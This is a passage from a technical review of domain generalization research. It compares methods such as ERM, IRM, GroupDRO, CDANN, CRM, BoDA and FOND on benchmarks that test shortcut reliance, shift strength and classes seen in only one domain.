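In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested whether newer methods beat ERM under equal conditions. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers nine methods, including ERM, and six datasets. They trained 7,402 networks and used training-domain validation throughout. Most of the methods are specific to combined inputs, so the results provide little evidence about the seven methods in this report.

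In sentiment analysis, the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%. The differences were larger in other tasks. In recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound, MBCD scored 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the best method, MOOSA, scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but of these three tasks, that is true only of sentiment analysis.

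No method did best on every benchmark. MBCD came last in fault diagnosis with 69.1% accuracy, slightly below ordinary training (ERM). A network trained on data from the target domain diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly, almost 22 points more than MOOSA.

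## Do the standard benchmarks test reliance on shortcuts?

ERM's strong scores on DomainBed have two possible explanations. Shortcuts may do little harm in practice, which would leave methods designed against them with little to fix. Alternatively, the shortcuts may still work in the benchmarks' new domains, so a model that relies on them can score well. The evidence suggests that most of these benchmarks test shortcut reliance poorly, but that doesn't mean the methods would beat ERM on better ones.

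### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues described a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers train many models on the same data and plot each one as a point, with its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains on one axis and its accuracy in a new domain on the other. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line. The formal condition, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state it, is that for every model $f$

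$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so going from 96% to 98% changes the transformed value more than going from 50% to 52%. The line rises if $a$ is positive, and a small $\epsilon$ means the points lie close to it.

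A model that learns a harmful shortcut should gain accuracy in the training domains and lose accuracy in the new one, which is the opposite of the rising line. Many researchers have therefore taken the rising line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Qiao and Low found that methods that resisted label noise on artificial data did no better than ERM on real images. They similarly conjecture that ERM's failures from spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice.

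A 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt adds further support. They used tables of data about people to predict outcomes such as income. Models that used every available feature consistently did better in new domains than models restricted to features that plausibly cause the outcome. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had some of the least stable links with the outcome. Many of the other features had links that hardly changed, so the models with all the features had plenty of reliable cues. Nastl and Hardt's study shows that non-causal cues can be harmless, but it can't show what happens when their link with the outcome changes.

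### When a new domain exposes a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a benchmark with accuracy on the line can't test reliance on harmful shortcuts. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), explains that the main condition is for the shortcut's correlation with the label to reverse in the new domain, or for its signal to become weak enough relative to the noise.

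Colored MNIST shows why a small change isn't enough. The table compares three hypothetical models that follow colour on none, a random half or all of the images, and follow shape on the rest. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images, and shape agrees with it in 75% of images in every domain. The last three columns give the models' accuracy in new domains where colour agrees with the label 80%, 50% or 10% of the time.

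| Images on which the model follows colour | Training domains | New domain, 80% | New domain, 50% | New domain, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

In the 80% domain, colour is less reliable than in training, but the model that always predicts from colour is still the most accurate. A benchmark with this test domain would show accuracy on the line and favour models that use the shortcut. The ranking reverses only when colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, because shape then predicts the label better.

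The drop in accuracy from training to test can overstate the damage done by a shortcut. The colour rule falls 75 points, from 85% in training to 10% in the 10% domain, but *WOODS* (2022) points out that no model could have reached 85% there, because the best stable cue gives only 75%. A model trained on all three domains follows shape, so it is fairer to compare the colour rule with that model, which gives a loss of 65 points.

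Real models usually combine cues instead of choosing one. Machlanski and colleagues simulated this with a number $y$ to predict, a stable feature $x$ and a set of unstable features $r$:

$$y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \text{noise}$$

The strength $s$ of the unstable link is 1 in training. Machlanski and colleagues tested $s = 1$, where the model with all the features did better, and $s = -1$, where the model with only $x$ did better. The values in between follow from the formula. If $x$ and $r$ are independent, the noise has a variance of 1 and $V$ is the variance of $b^{\top}r$, the expected squared errors with unlimited training data are

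$$\text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2V,\qquad \text{only } x\text{: } 1+s^2V$$

The two errors are equal at $s = 0.5$. With $V = 4$, a drop in strength to 0.6 gives an error of 1.64 with the unstable features and 2.44 without them, so they still help. At $s = -1$, the errors are 17 and 5. In this example, using the unstable features increases the error in a test domain only if their link with the outcome has lost more than half its strength.

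### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training domains also tend to have higher accuracy in the new domain. They call such benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Examples include PACS with sketches held out and TerraIncognita with one of its camera locations held out. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained thousands of models and found that the correlation between accuracy in the training domains and in the new domain was 0.81 on PACS and 0.89 on TerraIncognita.

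Colored MNIST tests reliance on shortcuts only when the domain with reversed colours is the test domain, because even ERM learns shape when either of the other domains is held out. Whether a benchmark does so therefore depends on which domains are used for training and testing, as well as on the dataset.

Koyejo, who co-wrote the audit, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In one collection of chest X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tubes would miss patients who have not yet been treated. It would still do well at a new hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs already had tubes. The test set needs enough untreated patients with collapsed lungs to expose the problem.

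The audit suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations. It also found harmful spurious correlations in CivilComments, so the problem isn't confined to images. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared results on test sets from new domains with known shortcuts in existing models. The test sets differed widely in how well they measured robustness to those shortcuts.

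Whether the line rises also depends on which models the researchers include. If every model relies equally on a shortcut, the models differ in other skills, and the line may rise even though all of them do badly. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a more diverse set of models produced other patterns on some real datasets.

### OODSelect: looking inside the test set

An average over a test domain can also hide a shortcut that fails on only some of the images. Suppose model A is 70% accurate in the training domains and model B is 90% accurate. In the new domain, a shortcut works for 800 images and fails for 200. On the 800, the models again score 70% and 90%, but on the 200, A scores 60% and B only 30%. B is still more accurate overall, by 78% to 68%, so the benchmark shows accuracy on the line.

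Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such images without knowing the shortcut:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains.
2. Record which images in the new domain each model classifies correctly.
3. Give each image a selection weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and choose how many images, $S$, to select.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between training-domain accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as low as possible.

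The objective is

$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{train}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{s}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{s}$ contains each model's accuracy on the selected images, and the penalty keeps the selection close to the chosen size. The procedure never changes the models or their training-domain accuracies. It selects only test examples.

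For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, their threshold for a reversed line.

| Dataset and held-out domain | Test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
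| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-ray subset reaches the size mentioned in the paper's summary, more than half the test set. The correlation was 0.86 over all the X-rays and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected ones. On TerraIncognita, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 photographs. Some of the selected bobcat photographs are infrared or show a partly hidden animal, while those left out tend to show a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

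### Could these subsets be artefacts?

OODSelect searches for a reversal, so finding one isn't surprising in itself. With tens of thousands of images to choose from, it might just collect those that the better models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

They chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal on the chest X-rays persisted, though more weakly, even when the two sets contained different types of network. So the pattern isn't specific to the models used to choose the images. But both sets of models were tested on the same images, so this check doesn't show that the reversal would appear on new images from the same hospital.

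They also tried simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set. The images that models misclassified most often gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect probably doesn't just collect hard or mislabeled images. The images least like the training data often gave a positive correlation. A correlation based on the models' ranks, which a few unusual models can't distort, showed the same reversals as the ordinary one.

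Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance, even though the researchers selected each one separately. This is weaker evidence because every search used the same objective and the same record of right and wrong answers.

The chest X-rays come with patient information, which allows a more direct check. Images without any finding made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full test set. But the subset differed significantly in sex, race, support devices and certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, whose share was 68% instead of 61%. For three of the photograph datasets, the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. The descriptions, such as "frost" and "motion blur" for TerraIncognita, weren't consistent enough to identify a shortcut.

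These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the largest reversals, but they don't establish that shortcuts cause the reversals. For example, the new hospital may label borderline X-rays differently from the training hospitals. A model that learns the training hospitals' labeling habits more closely would then do better at those hospitals and worse at the new one, even if it relies only on signs of disease.

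OODSelect also needs labels from the new domain. A developer without those labels might use algorithms that predict a model's accuracy in a new domain, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current ones fail on datasets whose subgroups carry strong spurious correlations. The algorithms worked much better on the separate classes of PACS, so dividing the data into subgroups does not cause the failures.

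### OoD-Bench: comparing methods by kind of shift

Even if most benchmarks contain few changed correlations, methods might still help on datasets chosen because their correlations change. Ye and colleagues tested this in OoD-Bench by measuring both diversity shift and correlation shift, then comparing methods.

The researchers train a network to tell training images from test images. They also give it the class label, so it can learn features whose distribution, or whose link with the class, differs between the two sets. They then estimate how common each feature value is in each set, and treat values that are almost absent from one set as missing from it.

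They checked the procedure on versions of Colored MNIST. As they made the link between colour and digit in the test data more like the one in the training data, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0, while the estimated diversity shift stayed at 0. When they coloured the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift was 0.

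PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 showed mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) showed mainly correlation shift. DomainBed's datasets of real images therefore mainly test models on new kinds of input. Diversity shift can break a shortcut by removing its cue, such as daylight in infrared images, but not by reversing the cue's correlation with the label.

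Ye and colleagues compared sixteen methods, using a ResNet-18 for all datasets except Colored MNIST. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it was below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table shows selected results. Like DANN, MMD aligns features across domains, but it doesn't use a discriminator.

| Method | Diversity shift, average accuracy | Diversity shift, total score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation shift, total score |
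|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| V-REx | 70.0% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
| Inter-domain mixup | 69.4% | −2 | 27.6% | 87.5% | 72.5% | −1 |
| DANN | 69.6% | −2 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

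RSC and MMD did best on diversity shift, and V-REx and GroupDRO did best on correlation shift. No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift. RSC's lead on diversity shift fits its design, since it trains a network to cope when a cue is missing.

However, the scores exaggerate small differences. MMD gets +1 on PACS for beating ERM by 0.2 points and only −1 on TerraIncognita for trailing it by 4.3, so it ties for first place even though its average accuracy is below ERM's. V-REx and GroupDRO have positive scores on correlation shift only because of Colored MNIST, where GroupDRO's 32.5% accuracy is still worse than guessing.

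On CelebA and NICO, no method beat ERM by more than about two points. With test-domain validation, IRM had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST but fell behind ERM on CelebA. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations. So the choice of benchmarks can explain why ERM looks safe in DomainBed, but not why other methods fail to beat it by much on the more realistic datasets.

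### Robustness at one strength of shift

Most benchmarks also test each shift at a single strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, varied the strength by adding noise to MNIST digits at eleven levels, from 0 (no noise) to 10. They trained models on levels 0 and 1 with ERM and more than 20 other methods, then tested them on the higher levels.

The models that did best at level 4 lost more than 10 points of accuracy on average at level 5. The next table shows the three models out of 20 that were most accurate at level 4 for several methods. The small network has about 0.4 million parameters, and ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

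| Method | Small network, level 4 | Small network, level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 5 | ResNet-50, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| RSC | 84.3% | 39.6% | 88.4% | 64.6% | 39.2% |
| GroupDRO | 74.0% | 29.9% | 82.4% | 53.1% | 30.5% |
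| Inter-domain mixup | 93.2% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

With ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling would look practically equal on a benchmark that tested only level 4. At level 6, spectral decoupling is almost 22 points ahead, although ERM's result there varies by about 15 points between models. The ranking of methods also depends on the network. Inter-domain mixup beats ERM by 43 points at level 6 with the small network but trails it by 28 with ResNet-50.

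Li, Hong and colleagues attribute ERM's sudden drop to its apparent reliance on small local details of the digits, which predict the class well under light noise but vanish under heavier noise. They infer this reliance from maps of the image areas that influenced ERM's predictions. The method that did best at the highest noise level relied more on the digit's overall shape.

They found a similar drop on photographs altered to look as if taken in poor light. Adding training domains with other noise levels reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Training on strongly shifted data protected the model against all milder shifts on some tasks, but on others it helped little or even lowered accuracy under milder shifts.

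## What happens when each class comes from only one domain?

In the standard benchmarks, each training domain usually contains every class, but real datasets are often less complete. A developer may have plenty of images from the target domain for some classes and none for others, and may fill the gap from another source, as with the borrowed images of bicycles. Banatt and colleagues tested all seven methods in this situation and found that training on the combined data can produce a much worse model than training on the borrowed data alone. None of the methods reliably prevented this.

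The surrogate domain is the source of the borrowed images. In-classes have training images from the target domain, while out-classes have training images only from the surrogate domain. The accuracy that matters here is on out-classes in the target domain, such as bicycles in the developer's own street scenes. In these experiments, the training data that reduce accuracy come from the target domain itself. Researchers call a loss of accuracy from added training data negative transfer, and they usually blame data from a source that is too different from the target.

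### Green and red digits

Banatt and colleagues split MNIST into two random halves and coloured the digits green in one half, the target domain, and red in the other, the surrogate domain. The digits 0 to 4 are the in-classes, and 5 to 9 are the out-classes. Unlike in the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, the labels contain no added noise, so shape alone is enough to classify almost every digit.

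| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All green digits | All green digits | 96.8% |
| All red digits | All green digits | 96.2% |
| Green 0–4 and red 5–9 | All green digits | 49.8% |
| Green 5–9 | Green 5–9 | 97.4% |
| Red 5–9 | Green 5–9 | 97.2% |
| Green 0–4 and red 5–9 | Green 5–9 | 0.0% |
| Green 0–4 and red 5–9 | Green 0–4 | 98.1% |

A network trained on red digits recognizes green ones nearly as well. But when the training data also include green digits from 0 to 4, accuracy on green digits from 5 to 9 falls from 97.2% to 0.0%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

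The network classifies every green 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 as one of the digits from 0 to 4, with little pattern in which one it picks. Banatt and colleagues infer that it has learned a rule with two steps:

1. Use the colour to narrow down the classes. A green digit must be 0 to 4, and a red digit must be 5 to 9.
2. Use the shape to choose among the remaining five.

This rule gives the right answer for every training image. For a green 7, however, step 1 excludes the right answer before shape has any effect.

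In the original Colored MNIST, a network can ignore shape and still do well in training, but here colour only narrows ten classes to five. To classify the red digits, the network has to learn what distinguishes a 7 from a 9, but it doesn't apply this to green ones.

### The same effect in photographs and drawings

Banatt and colleagues repeated the experiment on PACS and VLCS with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They used every ordered pair of domains as surrogate and target, which gives 12 shifts per dataset. The in-classes were the first three classes in PACS (dog, elephant and giraffe) and the first two in VLCS (bird and car). The table shows accuracy on the out-classes in the target domain for some of the shifts, and the average over all 12.

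| Dataset | Surrogate | Target | Surrogate out-classes only | With target in-classes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo | Sketch | 65.4% | 0.4% |
| PACS | Art painting | Sketch | 73.0% | 4.3% |
| PACS | Photo | Art painting | 60.0% | 27.7% |
| PACS | Art painting | Photo | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| PACS | Average of 12 shifts | | 58.7% | 26.8% |
| VLCS | LabelMe | Caltech101 | 85.8% | 0.3% |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | SUN09 | 79.4% | 55.6% |
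| VLCS | SUN09 | LabelMe | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | Average of 12 shifts | | 76.2% | 36.2% |

Adding target data lowered accuracy in all 24 shifts except SUN09 to LabelMe. On PACS, accuracy ended below 8% in all six shifts that involve sketches, while random guessing among the seven classes would score 14%. Banatt and colleagues also found negative transfer between computer-generated and real images in VisDA2017, which has 12 classes.

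They observe that the harm seems worse when the domains are further apart. This fits the two-step rule, because a network must be able to recognize the domain to use it as a cue, and sketches are easy to tell from photographs. But the harm can also occur without an obvious difference in style. Accuracy fell by 40 points on average on VLCS, where all the images are photographs.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the combined data seem to help. Without any surrogate images, a model would never recognize the out-classes. On the shift from photos to art paintings, for example, adding the surrogate images would raise accuracy on the out-classes from 0% to 27.7%. The developer would notice the problem only by comparing this result with the 60.0% accuracy from training on the surrogate data alone.

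### Is the target data really the cause?

A difference in the number of classes weakens the comparison. The surrogate-only network was trained only on out-classes, so on PACS it effectively chooses among four classes, while the network trained on the combined data chooses among seven. The harder task alone could lower the second network's accuracy somewhat.

This is unlikely to explain most of the loss, given a control experiment in which Banatt and colleagues took the in-classes from a third domain instead of the target. With art paintings as the target, for instance, a network might learn the in-classes from sketches and the out-classes from cartoons. Such a network still trains on two domains and chooses among seven classes, but its accuracy was usually close to that of the surrogate-only network.

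There was some harm when the in-classes came from photos, the out-classes came from cartoons or sketches, and the target was art paintings. Banatt and colleagues point out that photos and paintings look alike. A network that has learned to associate photos with the in-classes may therefore do the same with paintings.

Adding surrogate images of the in-classes, so that these classes came from both domains, left the harm about as large. In the digits example, this would mean adding red digits from 0 to 4. A red digit could then belong to either group of classes, but a green digit would still always be from 0 to 4.

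The harm began to fade once target images of the out-classes were added in numbers equal to about 5–20% of the surrogate images. A developer with 1,000 surrogate images of bicycles might need 50 to 200 from the target domain. As more target images were added, the surrogate images became less useful, and beyond some point there was little reason to use them.

### How the seven methods did

Banatt and colleagues tested the methods directly on the 12 PACS shifts. They gave IRM, GroupDRO and CDANN domain labels that marked the target in-classes and the surrogate out-classes as two domains. For each method, they report how many points accuracy fell when the target data was added. The means and counts in the following table are calculated from their results for the individual shifts.

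| Method | Mean drop, in points | Largest drop, in points | Shifts with a smaller drop than ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.7 | 75.2 | – |
| MixUp | 26.4 | 52.6 | 9 of 12 |
| CutMix | 30.7 | 53.2 | 7 of 12 |
| RSC | 29.4 | 68.5 | 8 of 12 |
| Spectral decoupling | 29.8 | 69.9 | 7 of 12 |
| IRM | 37.4 | 76.7 | 1 of 12 |
| CDANN | 22.8 | 50.2 | 9 of 12 |
| GroupDRO | 12.3 | 36.0 | 11 of 12 |

GroupDRO clearly did best, although it still lost 36 points on the shift from photos to sketches. CDANN and MixUp helped somewhat. CutMix, RSC and spectral decoupling were hardly better than ERM on average, and IRM was worse.

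Banatt and colleagues report these drops in accuracy but not the accuracies themselves. A method that does badly with surrogate data alone has less room to fall, so its drop may look small. This is less of a concern for GroupDRO, because the surrogate-only data contain a single domain, and GroupDRO with a single group is the same as ERM. If both started from the 58.7% that ERM averaged in the earlier experiment, GroupDRO would end at about 46% and ERM at 27%.

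The ERM results also vary between the two experiments. The average drop is almost the same in both, at 31.7 and 32.0 points, but the drop from sketches to photos is 13.6 points in one and 30.9 in the other. Differences of two or three points between methods therefore mean little.

In the validation data, as in the training data, in-classes came only from the target and out-classes only from the surrogate. A network that follows the two-step rule scores high on such data, so model selection would not have favored a setting of IRM or CDANN that avoided the shortcut. The experiments therefore can't show whether such a setting exists.

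Banatt and colleagues confirmed the basic effect with several types of network, including a vision transformer, but lacked the computing power to test very large models. The test is also somewhat unfair to the methods, since none was designed for cases where the training data includes part of the target domain and that part misleads the network.

### Why the methods don't exclude the shortcut

Banatt and colleagues measured how well each method worked but did not analyse why each one failed. The definitions of the methods suggest an explanation, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. The two-step rule correctly classifies every green digit from 0 to 4 and every red digit from 5 to 9, so a network that follows it can reach near-zero loss in both domains.

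When each class comes from only one domain, IRM's penalty disappears and GroupDRO has little loss left to reduce, as also happens when a network memorizes its training data. CDANN's class discriminators need each class to occur in at least two domains. Here every 7 is red and every 2 is green, so each digit occurs in only one domain and the discriminators give the featurizer no training signal.

CDANN's additional discriminator, which sees all classes, has the most extreme form of the problem that DANN has with unequal numbers of cats and dogs. Hiding the domain from this discriminator would also hide whether a digit belongs to 0–4 or 5–9. If the features were completely aligned, the error rates on green and red digits would add up to at least 100%.

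The methods that don't use domain labels don't prevent a model from learning the shortcut either. Spectral decoupling helps only if some training examples contradict the shortcut, and here none do. MixUp and CutMix transfer an image's colour along with its label, and RSC leaves the colour features in the finished network.

GroupDRO may have partly succeeded because the networks trained for only five passes through the data, so their losses may not have reached zero. Whenever the surrogate images had the higher loss, GroupDRO would have given the target images less weight, making training more like surrogate-only training.

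### When can data show what a missing combination looks like?

The training data fit two explanations equally well. Either colour has nothing to do with the digit, or green digits are never higher than 4. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study one such assumption. They suppose that the class $c$ and the domain $d$ each contribute a separate term to the probability of an image:

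$$p(x\mid c,d)=\frac{1}{Z(c,d)}\exp\big(-E_1(x,c)-E_2(x,d)\big)$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ can be any functions that allow the probabilities to add up to 1, and $Z$ is the constant that makes them do so. Suppose Waterbirds had no training images of waterbirds on land. The other three groups would then determine what such images look like, up to a constant:

$$\log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land})=\log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, water})-\log p(x\mid \text{landbird, water})+\log p(x\mid \text{landbird, land})+\text{const.}$$

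Comparing landbirds on the two backgrounds shows how a change of background alters an image, and the same change can be applied to waterbirds. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the data determine exactly those combinations of class and background that can be written as a weighted sum of the observed combinations, with coefficients that add up to 1.

If no digit appears in both colors, green digits from 5 to 9 can't be written as sums and differences of the combinations in the training data. Any sum that leaves only the class "7" also leaves the domain "red", because every 7 in the training data is red. Sharing a single digit between the colors would be enough to change this. If the training data also included red 2s, a green 7 would equal a red 7 minus a red 2 plus a green 2, and the same calculation would work for every other missing combination.

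Still, a shared class helps only if the training method makes use of it. Banatt and colleagues' ERM networks hardly improved when all the in-classes came from both domains. The theory also describes only what the data guarantee, and networks can do better in practice. For example, a network trained only on red digits has no guarantee for green ones, yet it classifies 97% of them correctly.

Compositional risk minimization (CRM) puts the theory to use in two stages:

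1. Train a network to predict the class and the side attribute together. The score for each combination is the sum of a class term and an attribute term, plus an adjustment for how common the combination is and a learned offset.
2. Calculate the offsets anew, including those for missing combinations, from the training images. Then treat all combinations as equally likely.

Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the removed groups.

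| Dataset | ERM, all groups | ERM, one missing | GroupDRO, all groups | GroupDRO, one missing | CRM, all groups | CRM, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 43.0% | 87.3% | 42.3% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% | 39.0% | 91.0% | 67.8% | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% | 7.5% | 57.0% | 34.3% | 74.7% | 58.7% |

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO lost its entire advantage over ERM, since it can't give more weight to a group that has no training examples. CRM lost only about seven points, but its calculated offsets are essential. When Mahajan and colleagues used the offsets learned in training instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 55.7%. CRM also requires every training image to be labeled with its side attribute.

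### Classes that are missing from some domains

A year before Banatt and colleagues, Yang, Wang and Katabi described a similar shortcut in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022). They trained networks on two collections of digits and varied the class proportions. When the proportions were the same in both collections, even if some digits were rare, the networks gave the same digit similar features in both. When the proportions differed, the features split by collection and accuracy was lowest. Yang and colleagues explain that a network can then lower its loss just by separating the domains.

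They also rearranged standard benchmarks to test networks on every combination of class and domain, including some with no training images. The table shows accuracy on those combinations.

| Method | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.9% | 63.3% | 14.4% |
| Mixup | 29.2% | 60.0% | 12.2% |
| IRM | 33.5% | 56.7% | 20.1% |
| GroupDRO | 34.5% | 51.7% | 13.5% |
| CDANN | 35.0% | 50.0% | 20.4% |
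| BoDA, best version | 43.3% | 66.7% | 21.7% |

For comparison, ERM was about 85% accurate on VLCS and TerraIncognita combinations with more than 100 training images. Some of the difference may come from the particular classes and domains that are missing. None of the four established methods beat ERM on all three datasets, and GroupDRO did not repeat the clear lead it had in Banatt and colleagues' test. The OfficeHome results are noisy; ERM's varied by about seven points between runs.

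BoDA, Yang and colleagues' own method, makes features of the same class similar across domains and pushes different classes apart. Let $\mu_{d,c}$ be the average features of class $c$ in domain $d$. For an image with features $z$, class $c$ and domain $d$, the basic loss is

$$-\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{d'\ne d}\log\frac{\exp(-\text{dist}(z,\mu_{d',c}))}{\sum_{(d'',c'')\ne(d,c)}\exp(-\text{dist}(z,\mu_{d'',c''}))}$$

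where $D$ is the number of domains. BoDA also adjusts the distances for the number of images in each combination. Common combinations then don't dominate the loss, and the features of rare combinations move towards those of common ones instead of the other way round. The best version retrains the classifier afterwards with equal numbers of images from each class. On VLCS this last step raised accuracy on the missing combinations from 35.7% to 43.3%.

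However, BoDA has the same limitation as CDANN. If every class occurs in only one domain, there is no average $\mu_{d',c}$ from another domain for the features to move towards.

### Domain-linked classes and FOND

Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, study a related problem in which the test domain is completely new. They call a class domain-linked if it occurs in only one training domain, and domain-shared if it occurs in several. Their method, FOND, tries to transfer what a network learns from the shared classes to the linked ones. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

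$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}+\lambda_2\left|\mathcal{L}_{\text{linked}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{shared}}\right|$$

The contrastive term makes images of the same class similar and images of different classes dissimilar. It gives extra weight to pairs from the same class but different domains, and to pairs from the same domain but different classes. The last term, which Kaai and colleagues call a fairness objective, keeps the loss on linked classes close to the loss on shared ones. The table shows accuracy on the linked classes when about one third and about two thirds of the classes are shared.

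| Classes shared | Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | ERM | 50.7% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 41.9% |
| About a third | FOND | 48.0% | 35.3% | 40.3% | 41.2% |
| About two thirds | ERM | 51.8% | 13.7% | 37.5% | 34.3% |
| About two thirds | FOND without fairness | 51.7% | 17.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% |
| About two thirds | FOND | 72.1% | 19.1% | 40.6% | 43.9% |

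FOND did better than ERM when most classes were shared, but not when few were. The two settings can't be compared directly, because the linked classes differ. Most of FOND's average gain comes from VLCS, where only one class was linked in the two-thirds setting, and the improvement there came with worse results on the shared classes. From the paper's description of its tuning, Kaai and colleagues seem to have chosen hyperparameters by accuracy on the held-out domains, which would make the results for all methods somewhat too high.

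If the domains shared no classes, FOND would have no pairs of examples from the same class but different domains. Its fairness term would also have nothing to compare, so FOND cannot address this case.

### When a few exceptions remain

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami et al., 2019) studies a milder case in which every combination of class and domain occurs, but some are rare. It uses CIFAR-10 with some of the images converted to grayscale. In five of the ten classes, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are in grey, and in the other five the proportions are reversed.

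A ResNet-18 trained on these data classified 89.0% of colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on grey images got 93.0%. So including colour images in the training data again lowered accuracy on colour images, but by four points instead of 97. The rare combinations are about 5% as common as the others, which is the lower end of the range where Banatt and colleagues found that the harm began to fade.

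Wang and colleagues compared several remedies:

| Method | Colour images | Grey images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| Oversampling of rare combinations | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, better of two versions | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Joint prediction of class and domain | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Domain-independent training | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

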